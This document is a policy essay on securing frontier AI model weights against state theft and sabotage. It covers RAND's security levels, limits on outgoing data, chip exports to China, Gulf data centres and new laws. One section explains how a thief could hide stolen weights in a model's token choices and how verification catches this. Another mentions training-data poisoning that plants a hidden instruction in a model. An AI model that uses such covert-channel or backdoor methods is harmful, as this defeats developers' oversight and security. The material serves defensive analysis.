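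They allow AI models outside the enclaves, but still on the isolated network, to write and run experiments on closely confined machines without a full human review of the code. This concession lets researchers keep experimenting quickly as long as an experiment doesn't need direct access to the most sensitive weights.

When checking software, the company has to consider what approved operations could do in combination, as well as each program on its own. A program that reads a single weight looks harmless, but someone who runs it often enough can copy the whole file.

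Attackers can also hide malicious code in software that a company already trusts. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told 80,000 Hours that hackers installed back doors in 18,000 organisations in the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

The chips need new features too. In the design, weights arrive at a chip encrypted and only the chip can decrypt them, so an attacker who controls the rest of the server still can't read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chip makers also generally don't promise security against physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection has to ask for it while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, years before delivery.

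A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances and interviews for the most sensitive jobs. They would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, but they doubt this vetting is enough against a leading state. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees.

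### How fast a model could leave

A limit on outgoing data is useful because it can still work after an attacker has got past every other defense. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send out a 2-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the same file would take about 23 days.

A thief may not need the whole file. A model can perform well with each weight stored in only four bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might give the thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

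| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the full file a year (RAND's SL4 limit) | 20 years | 2 years |

The SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 one because it covers every route out of the isolated network, including drives that staff carry. A company at SL5 would still have to keep its network connections within the SL4 limit.

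RAND wants hardware to enforce these limits, for example with cables that can't carry more data, because an attacker who takes over a computer can change its software settings. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limits through the network, which is a step toward SL4 but doesn't meet it.

Serving customers makes strict limits on outbound data much harder to meet. A large AI service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and one that sent a terabyte a day would use up RAND's monthly SL5 allowance in 72 minutes. RAND proposes putting the weights of commercial models in tamper-proof devices that can answer requests and carry out limited further training but can't output the weights.

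Such devices still seem some way off. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues drew on advice from more than 20 experts and officials, and ranked designing and building such a device eighth in importance among the field's priorities. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers, but the paper does not list this priority among those that could benefit the company.

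### Checking a model's answers for stolen weights

A thief who controls a company's servers could hide the weights in ordinary answers to customers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random. Where several tokens would fit, the thief can instead choose the one that encodes the next piece of the weights. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect and decode it.

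Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to catch this:

1. The company generates the random choices from a recorded number, called a seed, so that it can repeat them.
2. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on the customer's request and the finished answer, using the same seed.
3. The server checks whether the model would have chosen each token in the answer.
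4. It flags answers with mismatches that honest error is unlikely to explain.

The last step is necessary because tiny differences in arithmetic between computers sometimes change a token even when nobody has interfered. A careful thief can hide data only within that margin of error. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once, typically at three to ten times the speed.

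Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That would slow the theft at least 200-fold, so a thief who could otherwise hide a one-terabyte model in about a day's traffic would need more than 200 days.

The result is promising, but the largest model tested had about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3. The estimate also assumes that the thief needs the full terabyte. If a tenth were enough, the estimate would fall from 200 days to 20. The checking server must also stay out of the thief's control. Even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm investigators at a company that answers millions of requests a day.

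Delay is most useful for protecting an ordinary commercial model. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a thief who needed 200 days to copy such a model would gain little. Delay is less useful if the model can help someone make a weapon. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that he worries most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which would still be possible after its developer had built a better one.

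### Anthropic's plans through 2026

By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype of a related check, which could confirm that answers came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's aim was to make sure nobody had tampered with a model's outputs, so the prototype is not evidence that the company could detect hidden copying.

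The project was one of two security "moonshots" that Anthropic had begun by 2 April. The other was a mock research environment with extreme security. On 5 May Anthropic moved the first deadline for this work from 15 May to 30 September so staff could focus on general hardening. It also said its early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

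On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, and had studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to an isolated network. It had spent most of its effort on test environments to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not concentrated on the corresponding physical controls, "in favor of other work". Anthropic planned to start running models in isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date.

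Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of general hardening improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building more of its own. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will be able to automate or greatly speed up research as soon as early 2027. The work it expects to have finished by the time they can do so includes the mock research environment and central records of all critical AI development, but not general hardening.

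Some of this ordering is sensible. An isolated network is little use if an attacker can get in through a neglected account or an unlocked room, and RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next. But it says a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start on whatever will take longest while it is still completing the lower levels.

Anthropic has followed this advice only in part. It studied the changes to its computer systems that would take longest, but put off physical controls for the secure environment, which may require new buildings. A prototype without those controls can test whether researchers can work under the restrictions, but not whether a spy could get in.

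The ordering is consistent with a company that believes its forecast but doesn't think it can isolate its research in time, so it fixes what it can. It fits less well with a company that treats early 2027 as a deadline for protecting its models from states. The public roadmap doesn't promise to hold back such a model until the hardening is finished.

### How long it would take, and what it would cost

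Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 mostly range from two to five years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the longest, five years of research and development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. He thinks that if the country suddenly had to protect its AI systems from hostile states, it would be "years away" from being able to.

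The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to prepare well enough to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to work under the full restrictions from the start. The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

Even on this schedule, the first companies would be ready at least several months after early 2027, and perhaps two years or more after. Once prepared, they would still have to decide to switch before the model existed, or delay the model. Otherwise a state could have up to six months to steal it.

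Much of the delay comes from buildings and chips, which are hard to change once in place. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Nevo thinks secure data centres large enough for frontier work would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that no existing site could both make full use of frontier models and defend them from a state's top-priority operations.

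A site with a narrower purpose could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes centres that only run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. But they would have limited connections, software that stays fixed and few people allowed inside. That might suit a government agency that needs a model for sensitive work, but it would not suit researchers who change their code every day.

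The loss of productivity is harder to estimate. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most hinder work and collaboration. Anthropic built its test environments to measure this loss but has not published a figure, and no other developer appears to have published one.

The burden would also depend on the kind of work. Someone who only needs a model's answers could work almost normally through a narrow text connection. Someone who studies the weights directly would have to work inside the enclave, without interactive programming. Automation could reduce the burden, because a company whose AI agents ran most of its experiments would need fewer people in the protected rooms. But those agents would also produce more code for the company to check.

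### Starting with the most dangerous internal models

A company could avoid some of this cost by protecting only a few models at first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which a developer would list every model its staff use and assess which are riskier than its best public model. Those would get protection of at least about SL4. The list would cover several kinds of model:

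- models built for internal work, such as AI research
- versions without the usual safeguards, which staff use for testing
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the problem
- versions with fewer restrictions or greater ability in fields such as hacking and biology

Some of these models may never go through a full safety evaluation because the company doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not it is released. But a model could pass the threshold unnoticed if nobody evaluates it.

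The main advantage of starting with internal models is that strict data limits are much easier to impose. Suppose a company let 50 gigabytes a month leave the enclave that held its best research model. At about four bytes per token, that is 12.5 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 a day for each of 1,000 researchers. Nobody could read that much, though a researcher with many AI agents might need more.

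Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to get more use out of the allowance. The company could remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. It could also have the best model write only high-level plans, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

Differential security works poorly when an internal model shares its weights with a public one. Guarding the copies that run Claude Mythos 5, for example, would achieve little if a thief could steal the same weights from the copies that run Claude Fable 5. Strict protection for an internal version without safeguards would also add little, since a thief could train away many of the public version's refusals. Differential security makes the most sense for a model such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, provided that no public model has the same weights.

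It would also let the company learn which restrictions a small group can tolerate before imposing them on everyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff too, because researchers who find the conditions unbearable may evade the rules or leave. For a company that expects to automate research within months, starting with a small group is more realistic than isolating everything, although SL4 would not be enough if a state made the model a top priority.

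### Doubts that anyone can reach SL5

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about particular defences as well as about whether SL5 is attainable at all. Some said a company couldn't keep its weights secure unless it cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Supporters of limits on outgoing data considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still fail.

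Thiergart and colleagues leave several basic problems unsolved, including whether private vetting can stop a trained spy and whether even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance connection from a state. They also say that existing tools can't reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. Isolating the network doesn't remove that danger, because the company still has to bring in outside training data.

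Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager could certify that its buildings meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this would provide much assurance. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. The company would know that it had not reached SL5 if they got in, and would have good evidence of strong security if they failed, though another state might still know of a flaw that the American agencies had missed.

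## Data centres, suppliers, chips and foreign partners

An AI company could lose months of work if someone wrecked the cooling system at its largest data centre, even if it kept its model weights safe from spies. It also depends on landlords, chip makers and governments that it doesn't control. A developer that expected AGI within a few years would have reason to worry about all these risks and to turn down some profitable deals.

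### Rented buildings and imported parts

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which own the buildings, hire the guards and choose the equipment. Anthropic has said that security varies among its providers. It increasingly rents "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's layer of software. This removes some outside programs that might expose the model weights, but Anthropic has to secure more of each machine. In October 2026 Anthropic added "platform security" to its goals for July 2027 because it was relying more on these machines and on its own data centres.

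A developer that put security first would keep its best models at a few sites it had inspected, while one short of computing power would take capacity wherever it could find it. A company racing toward AGI also needs computing power, so serving ordinary customers from rented data centres with uneven security is consistent with either priority. Where the company keeps its unreleased research models would reveal more, but outsiders can rarely find this out.

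TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade could cut off the supply of chips even if no American data centre were attacked.

Other parts, including electrical and electronic equipment, come from China or pass through it. A controller that someone had tampered with could report normal temperatures while a hall overheated. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so they have to shut down soon after cooling fails. Manufacturers build the largest power transformers to order, and a replacement can take years. Gladstone AI, which criticised the companies' protection against espionage in 2024, warned in 2025 that cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months, and that China could then hold up replacement parts.

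Buying a Chinese transformer is only weak evidence that a developer doubts its own forecast. A company that expected AGI in two years might be especially unwilling to wait if the alternative would arrive a year later. It would have less excuse for failing to inspect the transformer or keep a spare, since these precautions cost little compared with a site worth billions of dollars.

Outside contractors are another weakness, since they install and maintain equipment that the developer's own staff may never open. People have already gained unauthorised use of an Anthropic model through contractors. *After Mythos*, by the former White House official Brianna Rosen and her co-author Covino, recommends that US agencies speed up technical standards for high-security data centres and test a small secure site with industry. The pilot would show developers what to ask of a landlord and roughly what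 it would cost.

### How sabotage differs from theft

A state with too few chips to exploit stolen model weights can still gain by sabotaging a competing project to deprive the rival of a working model. Sabotage is usually easier to undo than theft, because a company can repair a building or restore deleted weights from a backup, but can't recall a stolen copy.

Sabotage is worse when nobody notices it. An attacker could poison the training data so that a model obeys a hidden instruction or performs slightly badly, which the developer might blame on its own methods. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings. Isolating the plant's control network from the internet had not protected it.

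Measures that prevent theft may do little against sabotage, and some measures help with one while making the other easier.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the copying of weights | Does nothing to stop a harmful command or a power cut |
| Backup copies of the weights at other sites | Give a thief more places to try | Let the company recover if one site fails |
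| Isolated network | Blocks theft over the internet | Blocks remote attacks, but not tampered parts |
| Spare pumps and transformers | None | Shorten a shutdown |
| Training at a single guarded site | Leaves fewer entrances to watch | Gives an attacker one building to aim at |

The SL5 Task Force's design has this last problem, because each of its most protected zones must fit within a single facility.

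In the survey of security priorities by Gekker and colleagues, experts gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, above every technical measure. This makes sense because the threat can include missiles, and a company can put up fences and hire guards but can't threaten to retaliate against a foreign government.

### Would states attack a project that was about to succeed?

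The best-known argument about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state would try to stop a rival from using AI to gain overwhelming power. It would spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the site.

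No great power could count on completing a bid for dominance, because the others could attack its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it roughly describes the current situation. They want to make it more stable by having governments spell out what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and accept some inspection.

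The threat of attack depends partly on how likely a state thinks its rival is to succeed and how likely an attack is to prevent that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival completed a decisive AI system and 10 if it attacked, including the risk of retaliation. If an attack had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the larger loss, it would be worthwhile if the state thought the rival had more than a one-in-three chance of success (10 ÷ 30). If the rival reduced the attack's chance to 10 per cent by spreading its work over several sites, the attack would break even only if the rival was certain to succeed.

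A developer's public forecasts can affect its security. A company that tells investors its models may automate weapons research by early 2027 is also telling foreign governments. If those governments believe the forecast, they have more reason to interfere, whether or not the company believes it.

One difficulty with MAIM is that a rival has to know when to act. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether the model inside has begun to improve itself, and there may be no public sign of an unreleased model's progress. A state could therefore attack much too early or find out too late.

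Destroying one site may also only delay the company. It could restore the weights elsewhere and resume work on other computers, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. MAIM instead requires it to strike first, over a danger that may not be real, and risk war with a nuclear power, which many governments would hesitate to do. The threat of attack could also lead developers to hide their work or hurry to finish it.

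These objections are strong against the idea that threats of bombing will keep the peace, but weaker against the expectation that states will interfere secretly, since a state can poison data or bribe a technician with little risk of starting a war. So a developer that expects AGI soon has good reason to defend against sabotage even if MAIM fails as a theory of deterrence. Anthropic lists "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" in its security goals, but most of the controls it has described publicly are aimed at theft.

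### Building in the Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle were to operate it. The Gulf states offer energy, land and a lot of money. Supporters of such deals add that Chinese companies will build there if American ones refuse.

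In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, so G42's full allotment would use about 7% of the power at a one-gigawatt site.

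Reporting rules can make it harder to resell the chips or secretly rent them to a Chinese company. They help less against the host government, which controls the police, the power supply and entry to the country. The sites may also be easier to attack than American ones. Yemen's Houthi movement fired missiles and drones at Abu Dhabi in January 2022.

On 19 November 2026, a new US rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips in a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also abolished an export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. The US government now has a detailed system for controlling the chips in foreign data centres, but it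 leaves more of the decision about the models that run on them to developers.

In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to strengthen the Biden-era rule so that "transformative AI technologies are developed domestically". In an internal memo that WIRED published that July, Amodei opposed large training sites in the Middle East, arguing that they would give authoritarian governments power over the AI supply chain. He also said Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators.

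Amodei's distinction is reasonable if the concern is who physically controls the computers, since an investor without a board seat can't cut the power to a training run or enter the building. But a large investor can also gain influence, so critics could fairly call his position inconsistent.

Serving ordinary customers from a Gulf data centre is consistent with both a belief that AGI is near and normal commercial motives, because the developer gets computing power quickly and earns money for research. Training an automated researcher there would be much harder to reconcile with that belief, because a company that expected such a model to alter the balance of power would want it at home, or at least in a country whose government it trusted with the model.

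### Selling chips to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip. The detailed rule, issued in January, barred military use, required outside testing of the chips, and limited China to half the number sold to American customers, according to Newsday.

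By 11 May 2026, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 of these and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

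If 32 chips can run 100 AI agents, as in the earlier stolen-model example, the approved chips could run about 2.7 million. Far fewer chips than were approved seem to have arrived. Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why or for how long.

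Amodei called selling advanced AI chips to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Writing for Anthropic in July, he said the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, because China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips.

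Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more computing power lets a developer run more experiments and so find better methods, which then get more out of the same computing power. The essay cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study in which tighter controls would leave America with roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

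Nvidia replies that limits on sales could create long-term competitors and reduce American influence, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* reports. The company also says the sales support American jobs and go to government-vetted commercial customers. China is trying to replace American chips even when it is allowed to buy them, which counts against the first argument. But Chinese companies still want the chips, so Nvidia may be right that many would keep using American technology if both governments let them.

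The disagreement over selling chips to China depends heavily on timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, when a chip sold in 2026 would still be running. If that is right, a Chinese chip industry that caught up in 2035 would be too late to affect who built it first. If transformative AI is 20 years away, the chips sold today will be scrap by then, and a strong Chinese chip industry could matter much more than a few years' shortage of chips.

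Anthropic's position therefore fits its forecast unusually well. Chip controls also make sense for a company that can't stop a state from stealing its weights, because they limit how many copies of the stolen model the state can run.

The position also suits Anthropic's business, because its Chinese competitors sell cheaper models and fewer chips would hold them back. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had suggested that Anthropic used safety to shield its closed models from competition, according to Quartz (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that Anthropic's safety proposals can't be separated from its commercial interests. Amodei says protection from competition has never been his goal. His public comparison of Nvidia's sales to arming North Korea gives that claim some support, because it risked offending a company that supplies Anthropic and,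 as Semafor notes, is also a major investor in it.

Nvidia's sales, by contrast, can be explained by a desire to maximise revenue, whatever the company believes about AGI. A chip maker could believe AGI was near and still prefer that China depend on American hardware, but it would have to explain why that dependence would matter more than the models China trained in the meantime.

### Smuggled and rented chips

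China gets AI chips through smuggling as well as legal sales. US federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Taiwanese prosecutors brought their first criminal case over smuggled AI chips in May 2026, and investigators there raided 12 places. The Next Web (2026) reported that the crackdown had pushed the price of an Nvidia B300 server on China's grey market to about $1 million, nearly double the American list price. The higher price shows that the controls are making chips scarcer, but it also gives smugglers more to gain from each server.

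Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. On 3 December 2026 he told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and of lying to justify the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

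Senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Those suspicions are unproven, but the case shows why vetting only a developer's own staff is not enough, because a supplier's executives also know where its chips go.

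Until November, Chinese companies could avoid the export rules by renting chips abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule (BIS, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed.

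"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, enough to run about 2,400 AI agents under the earlier assumption. A Chinese developer could run a leading model on that many chips but could not train one. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer that rented small amounts from several unconnected companies would be harder to catch.

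Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on the older chips were needed. US policy therefore still allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China under licence, although Nvidia has stopped doing so and Beijing has mostly refused to accept the sales. The policy also restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries.

Nvidia responded to the pressure by saying it will require smaller cloud companies to verify the identity and location of the people who use its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). In 2025 it had rejected a "kill switch" for disabling exported chips remotely, because hackers could exploit it (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The argument suited a company that wanted to keep exporting, but it was also sound. If chips in American data centres had the same switch, a foreign state that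 learned how to use it could shut those data centres down without damaging any equipment. Checking a chip's location is much less dangerous.

### Which customers to refuse

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, even if they operate elsewhere. It said Chinese law can force such companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military purposes or to build competing models. Amodei later said the decision had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic was then earning about $5 billion a year.

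The refusal fits a belief in near-term AGI, but any company whose customers were copying its product would also have reason to refuse them. Alibaba still used Claude heavily in 2026, so the refusal didn't keep such customers out. Refusing customers does little unless the company can also identify them.

Anthropic has had a dispute with its own government. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the two sides failed to agree on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government used two separate laws to label the company a supply-chain risk.

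Courts have split over the two labels that call Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one label "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

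The majority based its decision on a fear of sabotage, this time by the supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An army does need to know that its tools will work, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly during negotiations, which is the opposite of secretly tampering with a product. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company without labelling Anthropic a threat.

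OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the break. It said the contract contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but critics thought the wording left the government more freedom to decide what the limits meant. A company might work with the military because governments are large customers, or because it sincerely believes AGI is near and thinks a democratic government should have the best models before its rivals do.

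Anthropic's refusal could follow from the same belief, but the company could also have refused without holding it. A company that expects its models to replace large numbers of people has more reason to worry about mass surveillance, because a government would no longer need thousands of analysts to read what it collected. The refusal also made it harder for Anthropic to defend its models against the most capable states. Anthropic can't do that without classified intelligence and other government help, some of which would come from the NSA, and the NSA is part of the department that Anthropic took to court.

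## Who should require and pay for stronger security

Even a developer that fears theft has reasons to spend too little on preventing it. Most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, and a developer that slows down to secure its models may lose customers to one that doesn't. One careful company also can't do much to protect everyone else, because a state that wants a leading model only has to break into one of the companies that have one.

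Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers have equally good models. A state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a company's model if its security is weak, and a 10 per cent chance if its security is strong.

| Companies with strong security | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three | 82% |
| Four | 67% |
| All five | 41% |

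The first of the five companies to strengthen its security lowers the state's chance of stealing a model by less than 3 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 26. A developer that acts alone therefore pays the full cost for very little public benefit. This is a strong argument for a rule that binds all five, though it is weaker if one company is clearly ahead, because a state would then want that company's model in particular.

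Companies have a selfish reason not to wait for a rule. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the US government will eventually find the danger intolerable and demand a security crackdown. A company that has improved its security step by step will then lose less research time than one that starts from nothing. But only executives who expect the crackdown will find this persuasive.

### Pledges and hired auditors

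On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company sets up: controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

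On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment on the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same day. A company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

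The controls Mascellino describes concern what a model might do, such as helping with a biological weapon or hacking into outside systems. They do not cover attacks on the model by spies, and they set no standard for security against state attackers, so an auditor could approve a company's controls even if a foreign intelligence service could copy its weights.

The administration prefers this approach over regulation. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord says laws may eventually make sense, and Anthropic already wants them. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, and a law would probably have taken much longer. But companies face no penalty for breaking a promise, and each one chooses its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor will check.

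The government could fix part of this cheaply by asking the companies to have their auditors check weight security too. An auditor who can already see internal systems could check which staff can access the weights and whether anyone has tested the limits on outgoing data. That would answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND had rated it without access to its internal systems.

### What state and European laws require

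Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

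These laws mainly require disclosure. They do not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, so a developer can comply while admitting that its defences would not stop a state attacker. Disclosure is still useful, because a company that misdescribes its security can face a penalty. But if auditors hold companies to their own frameworks, companies have a reason to promise less, and Anthropic has already narrowed its promise about insiders.

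California's reporting rule also has a large gap, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A government that stole a model to speed up its own research might hurt nobody for years, and the developer would have no duty under that rule to report the theft.

European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the machines they run on. Companies can sign a code of practice, published in 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is close to RAND's SL3, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and expected capabilities.

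That last requirement gives legal weight to a company's forecasts. A company that tells the public its models may soon automate weapons research would struggle to tell a European regulator that it expects no interest from foreign governments. But the company still makes the first judgement, and the code doesn't set SL4 or SL5 as a minimum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. European officials may also find it hard to judge the defences of an American data centre, especially without American intelligence about who is attacking it.

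### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic supported the state laws but no longer considers transparency sufficient, according to its policy on AI's rapid progress. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, proposes that the law require large developers to protect their whole development environment, including weights, training systems and the access they give to partners (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would have to hire testers to try to break in, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the testers found and whether the company had fixed them. The tests would cover algorithmic secrets and insider threats as well as weights.

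The framework would also close the gap in California's reporting rule by requiring developers to tell the agency within 15 days about any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, even if no one was hurt. Companies would report distillation attacks to the agency and to one another.

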